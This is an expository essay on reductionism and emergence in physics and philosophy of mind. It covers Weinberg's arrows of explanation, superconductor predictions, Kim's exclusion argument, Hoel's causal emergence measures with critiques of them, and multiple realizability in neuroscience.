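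Weinberg's own claim was about why laws are true. When scientists discover a generalization, they ask why it holds, and the answer consists partly of particular circumstances and partly of other generalizations. He pictured an arrow running from each law to the laws it explains, such as from Newton's laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This arrow runs against the order of discovery, because Newton worked out his law of gravity from Kepler's laws. Its direction does not come from formal logic either, where "A implies B" means only that A is never true while B is false, so any two true laws imply each other. Weinberg thought the direction had something to do with the greater generality of Newton's laws, but he could not say exactly what. He still insisted that it was a fact about the universe and not about how physicists behave.

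Weinberg considered it a remarkable discovery that the arrows seem to start from a common source, and he called this convergence "objective reductionism". Anyone who keeps asking why, "like an unpleasant child", ends up at the physics of the very small. In the 1920s this meant the quantum mechanics of electrons, nuclei and light, and by the 1970s the standard model, the present theory of particles and forces. Gravity stood somewhat apart in both cases. Things could have turned out otherwise. Vitalists believed that living matter needed modified laws, and Weinberg guessed that around 1900 Lord Kelvin still saw chemistry as a separate science no less fundamental than physics.

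In The New York Review of Books in 1995, Weinberg distinguished this view from "petty reductionism", the doctrine that things behave as they do because of their parts. A diamond is hard because of how its carbon atoms fit together, but Einstein explained Newton's theory of gravity by a new principle, not by breaking anything into parts. Weinberg also separated reductionism as a view of nature from reductionism as a research method. A forecaster may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but cold fronts behave as they do because of the properties of air and water, and no laws of weather hold independently of physics.

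Weinberg's view includes both determination and deducibility. He wrote that theories of thunderstorms can "in principle be understood as mathematical consequences" of deeper ones. He made exceptions for historical accidents and for what it feels like to be a particular person. His view did not require each higher-level kind to match a single physical kind, because an arrow of explanation could lead to a law of psychology even if the states in that law had many different physical realizers.

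Weinberg admitted that the phrase "in principle" covers very different cases. For chemistry he could name a method of calculation that would work on a big enough computer, but he knew of no method for calculating the nucleus of an iron atom from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks. He still believed that the theory explained the nucleus, but was "not really sure" what he meant by that. In 2008 Dürr and colleagues filled part of this gap by calculating the proton's mass from the theory to within a few per cent, though doing the same for an iron nucleus is still far out of reach.

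Historical accidents are a bigger difficulty for economics. Gresham's law depends on institutions that are products of history. Physics could explain the law only together with an enormous number of particular facts, which would provide much of the explanation. *Dethroning the Queen*, a chapter of *A Philosopher Looks at Science*, raises a broader doubt: physics has been improving for a long time, but the need for help from other sciences is still substantial. Weinberg did not expect physicists to take over the other sciences, so this does not refute him. His best evidence about economics is indirect, namely that nobody has found a force at work in markets that is absent from physics.

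In *Facing Up*, a review of Weinberg's essays, Anderson (2002) said that he agreed with 99 per cent of Weinberg's opinions but that the remaining 1 per cent was central to the book. The two seem close on the order of nature, but they disagreed about whether being near the source of the arrows gives a science a special claim to support. Weinberg called this nearness one credential among several and said that how much it should count was a matter of taste and judgement. One can accept the arrows without accepting the credential. The cosmologist Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, assumes that physics is advancing towards a unified theory but holds that sciences cannot be ranked by intrinsic merit.

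### Exact results from approximate theories

Laughlin and Pines made a stronger challenge in 2000, in *The Theory of Everything*. They began with the Schrödinger equation for electrons and nuclei, whose only parameters are the charges and masses of the particles and Planck's constant. They accepted that the equation is correct and governs almost everything on a human scale, but argued that some of the most precise facts about matter cannot be deduced from it.

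One of these facts is that the magnetic flux through a superconducting ring comes only in whole multiples of h/2e, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of the electron. The flux is roughly the amount of magnetic field passing through the hole. The usual derivation of this result is short.

1. A single wave with a phase θ describes all the electron pairs in the ring. Each pair has charge 2e (ignoring the sign).
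2. No current flows deep inside the metal. This requires the phase to change from place to place at a rate of 2eA/ħ, where ħ is h/2π and A is the magnetic vector potential.
3. Adding up A around the ring gives the flux Φ, so the total change in phase is 2eΦ/ħ.
4. The wave must have the same value after one full circuit, so the total change is 2πn for some whole number n. Therefore Φ = nh/2e.

The unit of flux is about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers, whatever metal the ring is made of. Laughlin and Pines argued, as Morrison later did, that physicists can solve the equation for a metal only approximately, so the exactness must come from broken symmetry, a "higher organizing principle" that would give the same result even if the equation changed. They concluded that the flux cannot be deduced from the equation.

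This conclusion does not follow. The four steps are themselves a deduction, and they give an exact answer because n has to be a whole number. They assume that the electrons form pairs with a common phase, but an approximate calculation can support that, since it only has to show that electrons group in twos rather than, say, fours. Morrison herself notes that Weinberg derived flux quantization from broken symmetry.

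Insensitivity to detail does not prevent deduction either, because a result that follows from many different microscopic theories follows from each of them. But it does give some support to those who deny explanatory sufficiency, as Putnam's peg does, because most of what the full equation contains makes no difference to the flux.

Laughlin and Pines used the term "quantum protectorate" for a state of matter whose low-energy behaviour depends only on such a principle. Every crystal carries sound, for example, so detecting sound in a crystal reveals little about its atoms. They suggested that empty space might be similar, and that the standard model might describe only the low-energy behaviour of something unknown. If so, physicists might never be able to trace Weinberg's arrows to their source, even if one exists.

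### The cost of solving the equation

Laughlin and Pines also argued that no computer will ever have enough memory to solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles. If the wavefunction of one particle takes N numbers to store, the wavefunction of k particles takes Nᵏ. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one particle needs 1,000 numbers and ten particles need 10³⁰. Even if each particle has only two possible states, a wavefunction for 300 of them consists of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, numbers called amplitudes, one for each combination of states. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

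This argument depends on limits to computing resources, which an ideal reasoner would not have. Some problems in physics have no general method of solution even with unlimited resources, but that is a separate matter. Even in practice, the argument limits what anyone can store more than what anyone can predict. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the lowest energy of a system of electrons depends only on their density, which is a function of three coordinates however many electrons there are. Nobody knows the exact formula, but physicists have good approximations. Other methods sample the wavefunction or keep only its important parts. In 2020 Eriksen and colleagues reported a blind test in which several groups calculated the correlation energy of benzene, the part of its energy that simpler methods miss, treating 30 electrons in a standard simplified description. Their answers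 typically differed by about 0.15 per cent.

Laughlin (1999), in *Fractional quantization*, described giving his graduate students a take-home exam he considered impossible, in which they had to deduce superfluidity, the frictionless flow of very cold helium, from first principles. But in 1987 Pollock and Ceperley had simulated 64 helium atoms, starting from quantum mechanics and a formula for the force between two atoms. Superfluidity appeared at about the right temperature without being put in. Their force formula relied partly on measurements, so they had not started from electrons and nuclei alone. The result fits Weinberg's remark about the computer tape, because the behaviour was in the output, but they needed the concept of superfluidity to find it and to work out from the simulated atoms how much of the liquid was superfluid.

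### Predicting superconductors

Superconductivity is a good test of the constructionist hypothesis because it was Anderson's example of something that took physicists decades to explain after they had the laws. Theorists can now predict the temperature below which some materials that nobody has yet made will superconduct. Their biggest successes have been with hydrogen-rich compounds at more than a million times atmospheric pressure (about 100 gigapascals).

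| Compound | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen sulfide, H₃S | 191–204 K at 200 GPa (2014) | 203 K at about 155 GPa (2015) |
| Lanthanum hydride, LaH₁₀ | 274–286 K at 210 GPa (2017) | 250–260 K at 170–200 GPa (2019) |
| Lanthanum scandium hydride, LaSc₂H₂₄ | up to 316 K at 167 GPa (2024) | up to 298 K at roughly 200–260 GPa (2025) |

Duan and colleagues made the first prediction. Drozdov and colleagues made the first measurement while following up a different calculation, in which Li and colleagues had predicted that ordinary hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, would superconduct at about 80 K. Under pressure the H₂S broke down and formed H₃S, the compound that Duan and colleagues had studied. The last measurement in the table, by Song and colleagues, is at room temperature.

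The table leaves out less successful predictions. In their 2017 calculations for lanthanum hydride, Liu and colleagues also predicted that the yttrium compound YH₁₀ would superconduct at up to 305–326 K. When Kong and colleagues squeezed yttrium and hydrogen together, they obtained YH₉ instead, which superconducts at up to 243 K. Even so, errors of 10 or 20 per cent are small for a property that nobody could calculate before 1957.

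Theorists also use such calculations to survey many materials at once. Gao and colleagues (2025) analysed calculations for more than 20,000 metals and concluded that superconductors of this conventional type are extremely unlikely to work at room temperature and normal pressure.

Laughlin and Pines accepted that physicists could sometimes predict transition temperatures with help from experiment. Their main example of failure was the cuprates, copper compounds that superconduct at unexpectedly high temperatures by a mechanism still in dispute. They thought deduction from the microscopic equations probably could not explain these materials, even in principle. Cui and colleagues (2025) have since calculated the strength of pairing in several cuprates from their atomic structure, reproducing the known effects of pressure and of the number of copper-oxygen layers. They did not predict the transition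 temperatures, but their results make Laughlin and Pines's conclusion look premature.

### What the calculations borrow

None of these predictions starts from the laws alone. Duan and colleagues treated the nuclei as fixed points, solved approximately for the electrons, and searched for the crystal structure with the lowest energy at each pressure (strictly, the lowest enthalpy, which allows for the pressure). They then calculated how the crystal vibrates and how strongly the vibrations attract electrons to each other. Finally they put the results into a formula that McMillan published in 1968 and Allen and Dynes later revised:

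T = (ω/1.2) exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))].

Here T is the transition temperature, ω is an average vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, λ is the strength of the attraction and μ represents the repulsion between electrons. For H₃S they calculated that ω is about 1,335 K and λ is 2.19. For μ they used the customary values, 0.10 and 0.13, rather than calculating it. These give transition temperatures of 204 K and 191 K respectively, which is the range in the table.

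Some of these borrowings are only shortcuts. Fixing the nuclei is reasonable because even the lightest nucleus is over 1,800 times heavier than an electron, and theorists can correct the approximation when it fails. It failed for lanthanum hydride. In 2020 Errea and colleagues showed that the crystal should distort below 230 GPa if its nuclei are treated as classical particles, but experimenters had seen a symmetrical structure at those pressures. Treating the nuclei as quantum particles, as the full equation requires, makes the symmetrical structure stable. Theorists can also calculate the repulsion instead of assuming its value.

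Electron pairing is different, because the formula makes sense only to someone who already has the idea. It is the kind of concept Anderson said each level needs. McKenzie similarly argues that a key step in understanding a complex system is finding an intermediate scale at which new entities interact only weakly, and pairs and vibrations are such entities. But pairing is not an extra law, since Leon Cooper showed in 1956 that even a very weak attraction makes two electrons pair up in the presence of the other electrons in a metal. Physicists could in principle have derived this before anyone had seen a superconductor, but they did it 45 years after Onnes's discovery, when they knew what they were trying to explain.

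Theory sometimes comes before experiment. In the early 1960s Brian Josephson, a graduate student attending Anderson's lectures at Cambridge, calculated that electron pairs should tunnel through a thin insulating barrier between two superconductors, so that a current flows with no voltage. Experimenters confirmed this within about a year. Laughlin and Pines wrote that no one could work out the rules of states like superconductivity from the equations alone, without experiments. Josephson did work out a new rule, but he started from the theory of electron pairs, not from the basic equation for electrons and nuclei.

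## Whether higher-level properties are causes in their own right, 1989 to 2026

Weinberg's arrows run from laws to other laws, and someone who accepts them can still say that an itch made a person scratch. Jaegwon Kim argued that physicalists are not entitled to say this unless they identify the itch with something physical. He set out this argument, which philosophers call the exclusion argument, in "The Myth of Nonreductive Materialism" (1989) and refined it in later books.

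### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose that someone feels an itch and scratches.

1. Some state of the person's brain realizes the itch, and settles that the person has it.
2. The itch is not identical to that brain state, because itches can have other realizers.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of the arm therefore has one, and the brain state is the obvious candidate.
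4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when bullets from two guns hit someone's heart at once.
5. Scratching is not like that. The two gunmen act independently, but the itch is there only because the brain state is.
6. So the itch does not cause the arm to move.

The same problem arises if the itch is said to cause only a mental effect, such as annoyance. Annoyance also has a realizer in the brain, and Kim held that the itch could produce the annoyance only by producing that realizer, which is another physical effect.

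Kim believed that itches have effects, and he directed the argument against step 2. If a human itch is identical to the brain state, as in a local reduction, then by causal inheritance it has all the brain state's powers, and there is no second cause to exclude.

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Downward Causation* (2011), restated the argument in terms of equations. A theory of atoms and forces has as many equations as unknowns, so it determines what every atom does, and adding an influence from a higher level would generally leave the equations with no solution. Carroll still counts choices and temperatures as real causes, because descriptions that use them have reliable rules of their own. He objects to mixing vocabularies, as in asking what feelings do to protons. But doctors also mix vocabularies when they ask whether anxiety raises blood pressure, so his rule would exclude some ordinary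 medical questions.

None of the six steps is specific to minds. In 2003 Ned Block worried that if every physical level had a deeper one beneath it, causal powers would drain away without end. Kim replied that the physical properties of large things keep their causal powers, because a table with a mass of ten kilograms has powers that none of its molecules has. But this reply does not cover the causal powers of money if Fodor is right that money matches no physical property.

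### The pigeon that pecks at red

Most replies reject step 4. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, trained to peck only at red things, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to produce the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Yablo concluded that the triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause, because a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should be enough to bring the effect about without including detail that makes no difference. Red and scarlet do not compete as causes, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Yablo suggested that mental properties are related to their realizers as red is to scarlet.

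This is close to Putnam's point about the peg, though Putnam was discussing explanations and Yablo causes. Yablo's point is compatible with step 3, since the scarlet colour is still physically sufficient for the peck. The comparison also makes mental causation easier to defend, because scarlet and crimson things resemble each other in colour, whereas Kim worried that the realizers of pain might have nothing relevant in common.

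On James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. In 2008 he applied this account to brain recordings from monkeys planning to reach for a target. Many patterns of neural firing correspond to the same intention. Changing the intention would change where the monkey reaches, while swapping one pattern for another with the same intention would not, so the intention is the better candidate for the cause.

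Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's original definition required an experimenter to hold other relevant variables fixed, and nobody can change an intention while holding every neuron fixed. Sober had met the same problem with the peg, whose shape nobody can change while keeping every particle in place. Woodward responded by exempting realizers from the requirement. That seems reasonable, since no experiment in psychology or economics could meet it otherwise. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, raises a remaining difficulty. Every intervention on the higher level is also an intervention on the lower one, so the experiment cannot show that the higher level has any power of its own. In Dewhurst's view, Woodward's approach supports higher-level causal *explanations*, which is less than many opponents of Kim wanted. Kim thought of a cause as something that generates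 its effect, so he could accept all of Woodward's results without giving up step 4.

Christian List and Peter Menzies made the dispute more exact in 2009. On their account, F makes a difference to G when two conditions hold:

- if F were present, G would be present;
- if F were absent, G would be absent.

Whether a property meets each condition depends on the possible situations most like the actual one. In the pigeon's case, red meets both conditions. Scarlet meets the first, but fails the second if the nearest alternative to a scarlet triangle is a crimson one. Here the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim expected. But if the only other triangle in the laboratory is blue, the pigeon would not have pecked without scarlet, and both properties make a difference. For a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet, red may fail the first condition. List and Menzies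 therefore held that exclusion holds in some cases and fails in others. They, too, granted Kim that the realizer is sufficient for the effect.

So the answer depends on which alternatives one considers, and it is not obvious that nature determines them. Laura Franklin-Hall raised a version of this objection against Woodward in 2016. If one compares scarlet only with some shade of blue, scarlet does as well as red by the test of proportionality.

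All of these replies are compatible with reduction. Butterfield (2011), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, endorses List and Menzies's argument for higher-level causes but also holds that reductions between physics and the other sciences are common, where a reduction is a deduction that uses suitable definitions. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, wants more than difference-making and looks for higher-level features that depend on physical ones yet have a distinct efficacy.

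### Measuring causes in bits

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, who worked on consciousness, tried to settle the question by calculation. Their 2013 paper, *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, compared fine and coarse descriptions of small model systems and reported that the coarse description sometimes carried more causal information, a result they called causal emergence. If they were right, higher-level causes can exclude lower-level ones, the reverse of what Kim had argued.

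Their measure was effective information, which is how much knowing a system's starting state reduces uncertainty about its next state when the system is put into each possible state equally often. They measured uncertainty by Shannon's entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, which is one bit for a fair coin toss.

One example is a system with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself.

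1. Put the system into each state a quarter of the time. Each state then also comes next a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
2. Knowing that the system started in state 4 removes all the uncertainty. Knowing that it started in state 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. On average, ¾ × 1.585 = 1.19 bits remain.
3. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

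Now we can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A. A always leads to A, and 4 always leads to 4. If we put the system into each of these two states half the time, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit. Knowing the starting state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. Grouping has apparently added 0.19 bits.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel 2016) describes versions of the four-state system with any number of states. The fine description gives about 0.54 bits with eight states and about 0.01 with a thousand, while the grouped description always gives 1. Grouping can also raise the figure in deterministic systems. In a network of six logic gates, it raised the figure from 2.43 bits to 3 because many of the network's states had the same successor and grouping merged them.

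Hoel explained the gain by writing effective information as the product of two factors, log₂ n, where n is the number of states, and a score between 0 and 1 for how reliably each state leads to an effect of its own. Grouping states always lowers the first factor, but it can raise the second by a larger proportion. Hoel compared this to an error-correcting code, which makes a noisy telephone line reliable by using only some of the possible signals.

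### Where the extra information comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in 2017, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, that the whole effect was a "normalization issue". If the system is set to each of its four states equally often, it is in group A three quarters of the time. In Hoel's calculation for the grouped system, it is there only half the time, so the two calculations describe different experiments. The next table shows the results when both descriptions are of the same experiment.

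| Experiment | Description | Uncertainty about next state | Left once the start is known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 1 to 4 at ¼ each | Four states | 2 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| The same | A at ¾, 4 at ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| States 1, 2, 3 at ⅙ each, 4 at ½ | Four states | 1.79 bits | 0.79 bits | 1 bit |
| The same | A at ½, 4 at ½ | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Hoel had compared the first row with the last. Within either experiment, the two descriptions give exactly the same amount of information. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a coarse description of an experiment can never carry more information than the fine description of the same experiment. Aaronson explained this intuitively by noting that anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group, but not the other way round.

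The same arithmetic applies to a drug trial with four pills, where three are sugar pills of different colours and the fourth is a sedative that always works. If the experimenters hand out all four equally often, knowing which pill a patient took gives 0.81 bits of information about whether the patient falls asleep. If they give half the patients the sedative, it gives 1 bit. The increase comes from giving the sedative more often, and grouping the three sugar pills as "placebo" does not make the sedative stronger.

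Hoel thought Aaronson had misunderstood the theory, and wrote *A primer on causal emergence* partly in reply. The main defence, which already appears in the 2016 paper, appeals to randomized trials. Whether a drug works should not depend on how often doctors prescribe it, so researchers running a trial set that frequency themselves. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) add that every measure of causation they examined needs some distribution of interventions. Hoel has also argued that it would be absurd to weight the two positions of a light switch by the number of atomic arrangements that realize each.

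These are good reasons for not using natural frequencies, but they don't justify choosing a new set of frequencies at each level and crediting the system with the difference. One bit is also the most that any choice of frequencies can extract from the four-state system, so the grouped description only matches the maximum of the fine description. An experimenter can use the grouping to decide which interventions are worth distinguishing. That has practical value, and Dewhurst thinks it makes the higher-level pattern real, but it adds no causal power.

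Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, also traced the problem to a uniform distribution that does not come from the system, and found another problem in the averaging. Hoel's method allows groups whose members behave differently. Suppose state a has a 10 per cent chance of leading to c at each step and otherwise stays put, b has a 30 per cent chance, and c is permanent. The average for the group {a, b} is 20 per cent, which is wrong for both members, so the instruction "put the system into the group" is ambiguous. The errors also grow over time. If the system starts in a or b with equal probability, the chance that it is still in the group after ten steps is about 19 per cent, but the averaged model gives 11. Eberhardt and Lee call this a failure to commute, because coarse-graining and then letting time pass gives a different answer from letting time pass and then coarse-graining.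 Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, repeat a three-state example in which the grouping with the highest effective information has this defect.

### Levels that predict themselves

One way to avoid both problems is to ask whether a higher level can be explained without the lower one, instead of which level has more information. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses computer programs as its model. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

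Let X be the full history of a system and Z the history of some grouping of its states. Rosas and colleagues define three conditions.

- *Informational closure*: someone who knows the past of Z can predict the future of Z as well as someone who knows the past of X.
- *Causal closure*: the distinctions in the past of X that matter to the future of Z are the same as those that one can draw from the past of Z alone.
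- *Computational closure*: build the smallest model that predicts X as well as possible, and the smallest that does the same for Z. The states of the second are groups of states of the first.

They proved that the first two conditions are equivalent. For groupings of a system's present states, either condition implies computational closure. Computational closure does not imply either condition, because a model of Z may be a coarse version of the model of X and still omit a distinction that affects Z.

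In a system with states a, b and c, the group {a, b} is closed if a and b have the same chance of leading to c. States 1, 2 and 3 of the four-state system pass this test because none of them ever leads to 4. The invented states fail because their chances differ, at 10 and 30 per cent. The test applies Robertson's screening-off condition to a whole process. It does not need Hoel's separate interventions at each level, because it compares predictions of the same future within a single process.

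The Hopfield network is a more interesting case. It is a model of memory in which many on-off neurons store a few patterns, and at each step a neuron receives input from all the others. Rosas and colleagues show that this input can be written as a sum over the stored patterns, in which each term depends only on how closely the network's current state matches that pattern. With five patterns, the five numbers measuring these matches are enough to predict their next values as well as one could from the states of all the neurons. The researchers find a similar result for a walker on a network of tightly knit communities, where the chance of moving to each community depends on the walker's present community but not on its exact position there.

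Closure bears on Kim's argument because it can hold at two levels at once. In the four-state system, being in state 1 guarantees that the next state is in group A, and so does being in A. The higher level can therefore be self-contained even though the lower level is complete. The mathematics does not settle which level does the causing, so Kim could still answer that being in A only predicts the outcome, while the particular state produces it.

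Closure can also be trivial. Lumping all of a system's states together produces a description that predicts itself perfectly. A component that is pure noise also counts as closed, because nothing in the system, including its own past, helps predict it, so knowing the lower level gives no advantage. Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by looking at the smallest predictive model, which has only one state in both examples. They admit that these models are difficult to estimate from data on large systems. Nobody has used the method to show that an actual economy has closed levels.

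### Hoel's 2025 revision

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) objects that closure shows only that a higher-level description is valid, not what it contributes. The new theory uses a version of closure to filter groupings, which answers Eberhardt and Lee's complaint about mismatched groups. Hoel simulated each system at both scales from every starting state and discarded any grouping whose predictions differed from the fine description's within five steps.

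Hoel replaced effective information with two quantities to measure what the remaining groupings contribute. The *sufficiency* of a cause c for an effect e is P(e | c), and its *necessity* is 1 − P(e | not c). One version of the new score equals effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. This removes the advantage that the old measure gave large systems. The four-state system now scores 0.81/2, or 0.41, and its grouped version scores 1. Hoel also distributed the total gain over a sequence of increasingly coarse descriptions, so several levels can contribute without excluding one another.

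Hoel reports that the gains remain even when the higher-level frequencies are derived from the lower-level ones, as Aaronson demanded. The four-state example confirms this, since with weights of ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ and ½, the fine description scores 0.5 and the grouped one scores 1. Both descriptions carry exactly 1 bit, but the calculation divides that bit by log₂ 4 for the fine description and by log₂ 2 for the grouped one. The revision therefore technically meets Aaronson's objection, but it does so by measuring efficiency, the share of a description's distinctions that matter to what happens next.

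The comparison also changes the effect along with the cause. State 1 predicts perfectly that the next state will be in A, but it is a poor predictor of exactly which state that will be. With the effect fixed as the next state being in A, and the four states weighted equally, state 1 has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of only ⅓, because two of the three other states also lead to A. Group A scores 1 on both. This result puts numbers on Yablo's pigeon example and seems to be the most secure part of Hoel's theory.

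Hoel concedes that causal emergence disappears if every microstate has exactly one successor and one predecessor. This is awkward in a debate about fundamental physics, because the laws of classical mechanics and the quantum equation for an isolated system both have this property. Hoel answers that only a model of the entire universe would be closed in this way, and that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside. The emergence would then belong to the incomplete models that scientists use, and this fits Dewhurst's reading better than it fits a claim about extra powers in nature.

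Other recent work has not removed the original difficulty. In *A Law of Emergence*, Chen (2025) calculated effective information for blocks of various sizes in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. A single magnet gave 0.03 bits, a block of 16 by 16 gave 1.46, and a block of 32 by 32 gave 1.08. Chen takes the peak to mark the scale of greatest causal power. But Chen chose the interventions separately for each size, and the figures are per block. At 0.03 bits each, the 256 magnets in a 16-by-16 block would together account for about 7.7 bits, more than the 1.46 for the block as a whole. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that other researchers have corrected Hoel's original criterion by requiring that the higher-level states also predict the lower-level ones to a set accuracy.

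### Deducing the higher level

None of these theories counts against deducibility. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi stated in 2013 that the lower-level mechanisms in their examples completely specify the higher-level ones, and Hoel wrote in 2025 that causal emergence can occur when the higher level is fully reducible. Rosas and colleagues proved that the best prediction of a higher-level process from lower-level data is at least as good as the best prediction from the process's own past. An ideal reasoner could find the law of group A by adding three entries in one row of the four-state system's probability table. Kim's argument does not count against deducibility either, since its starting premise is that the physical state determines whether someone has an itch.

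The reasoner would still have to search for the right grouping. With unlimited time, it could test every grouping and keep the ones that are closed. But the number of groupings grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten. Hoel describes the search as infeasible for larger systems and relies on shortcuts. This is a serious obstacle for human scientists and a good reason to study markets or memories directly.

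## Testing the premise on nervous systems, 1999 to 2026

Kim's exclusion argument assumes that an itch can have more than one physical realizer, and Putnam's and Fodor's arguments against reduction rest on the same kind of premise. Most of Putnam's critics granted the premise and disputed what followed from it, and few philosophers had checked it against real nervous systems. Around 1999, several philosophers began to ask whether it is true of actual animals. Their findings bear on whether scientists can match the psychology of existing animals with kinds of brain activity, but not on strict identity, which even a merely possible exception would refute.

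### Brain maps and mismatched grain

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), a journal article expanded from their 1997 conference paper of the same name, Bechtel and Mundale looked at how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Putnam had written of physical-chemical states of the brain, and they called this notion of a brain state a philosopher's fiction. Neuroscientists talk about activity in brain areas, whose boundaries they draw partly by what the areas do.

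Neuroscientists also often compare species. Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 map divides the human cortex into 47 areas, studied 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he took to be counterparts. Neuroscientists still use his numbers. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey and expected the human visual system to have the same general organization. Brain-imaging researchers fit each person's brain to a common template, average the results, and still find a signal. Bechtel and Mundale thought such methods would work less well if every species, or every person, realized vision or speech differently.

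They also offered an explanation of why the premise had seemed so obvious. Putnam classified hunger coarsely, counting it as one state in humans and octopuses although the two animals look for different foods in different ways. But philosophers classified brains finely, so that almost any difference in tissue counted. If hunger and brain activity are both classified coarsely, the two animals may share one kind of each, and if both are classified finely, there are two kinds of each.

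The complaint about Putnam is fair, but it is easy to find a matching grain by coarsening the description of the brain until it fits. "Whatever makes an animal look for food" covers both brains but is a neural kind only in name. A real match needs a coarse category that neuroscientists have an independent reason to use. Brodmann's areas meet this standard because he drew their borders according to the types and layers of cells he saw. However, an octopus has no cortex, so his map doesn't help with Putnam's example.

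The evidence from brain maps has a related weakness. Mammals inherited their cortex from a common ancestor, so their brains should be alike whether or not a different brain could do the same job. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that the relevant evidence comes from traits that resemble each other without common descent. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, also quotes researchers studying the macaque visual system, who expect the accepted similarities between macaque and human areas to decrease as they learn more.

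Bechtel and Mundale also argued that facts about the brain have been useful to psychologists, and would have been of little use if psychological states were multiply realized. For example, studies of brain-damaged monkeys led Mortimer Mishkin and Leslie Ungerleider to distinguish a pathway for identifying objects from one for locating them. Psychologists would probably not have proposed this division from behaviour alone.

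This argument fails at its first step. Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, point out that realizers together produce the higher-level property, so well-established facts about them limit what that property can be, however many other realizers there are. They add that Fodor himself wrote in 1968 of "fit and mutual adjustment" between psychology and neurology. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare a psychologist to someone trying to learn the rules of chess by watching. People can play chess with coconuts, but if the front-row pieces all have the same shape, that is still a good clue that they move the same way.

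### Corkscrews, watches and eyes

Lawrence Shapiro objected in 2000 that not every physical difference makes a different realization. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal doesn't matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then posed a dilemma. If two things don't differ in the properties that matter to their function, they are the same realization. If they do, they will share few laws, and those few will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that camera eyes and compound eyes both enable animals to see.

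The second half of the dilemma is too quick, as an example from electricity shows. The resistance of a wire is

R = ρL/A,

where ρ depends on the metal, L is the length and A is the area of the cross-section. Aluminium has about 1.6 times the ρ of copper. An aluminium wire with 1.6 times the cross-section therefore has the same resistance as a copper wire of equal length. The two wires differ in the very properties that produce their resistance, but they carry the same current at a given voltage and give off the same heat. Electrical engineers rely on these laws every day.

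Ken Aizawa described this pattern in 2013 as multiple realization by compensatory differences, in which a change in one property makes up for a change in another. The higher-level property can therefore stay exactly the same, which Shapiro had doubted.

Carl Gillett thought that Shapiro and Kim had also misunderstood realization by assuming that the realizer and the realized property belong to the same thing and share causal powers. In scientific explanations, the realizers usually belong to a thing's parts. Aizawa and Gillett's example is a channel in a nerve cell's membrane that lets potassium ions through quickly and keeps other ions out. None of the channel's proteins can do this alone, but together they do it by shifting position when the voltage changes. Parts with quite different powers might therefore give the whole the same power, so Kim can't infer that pains differ just because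 their realizers do. This doesn't show that any two brains actually produce the same power from different parts.

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro set out conditions for deciding such cases. A summary appears in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). Things of types A and B are different realizers of a kind if:

1. one science, such as psychology, puts A and B in the same kind;
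2. another science, such as neuroscience, puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that lead the second science to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them;
4. the differences that matter to the second science go beyond the variation that the first science already recognizes within the kind.

In their phrase, the realizers must be "differently the same". A clockwork watch and a digital one qualify because they keep time by different mechanisms, gears in one and a circuit in the other. Two clockwork watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length do not qualify, because that difference is not part of how they keep time.

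Eyes are a harder case. A camera eye, like a human's, forms an image with a single lens, while a fly's compound eye has hundreds of small units, each with its own lens. In 2012 Shapiro and Polger denied that these were two realizations of one kind. They argued that the two eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, and do different things when described finely, because they respond to different ranges of light. In their 2016 book they counted the same pair as a genuine case of multiple realization.

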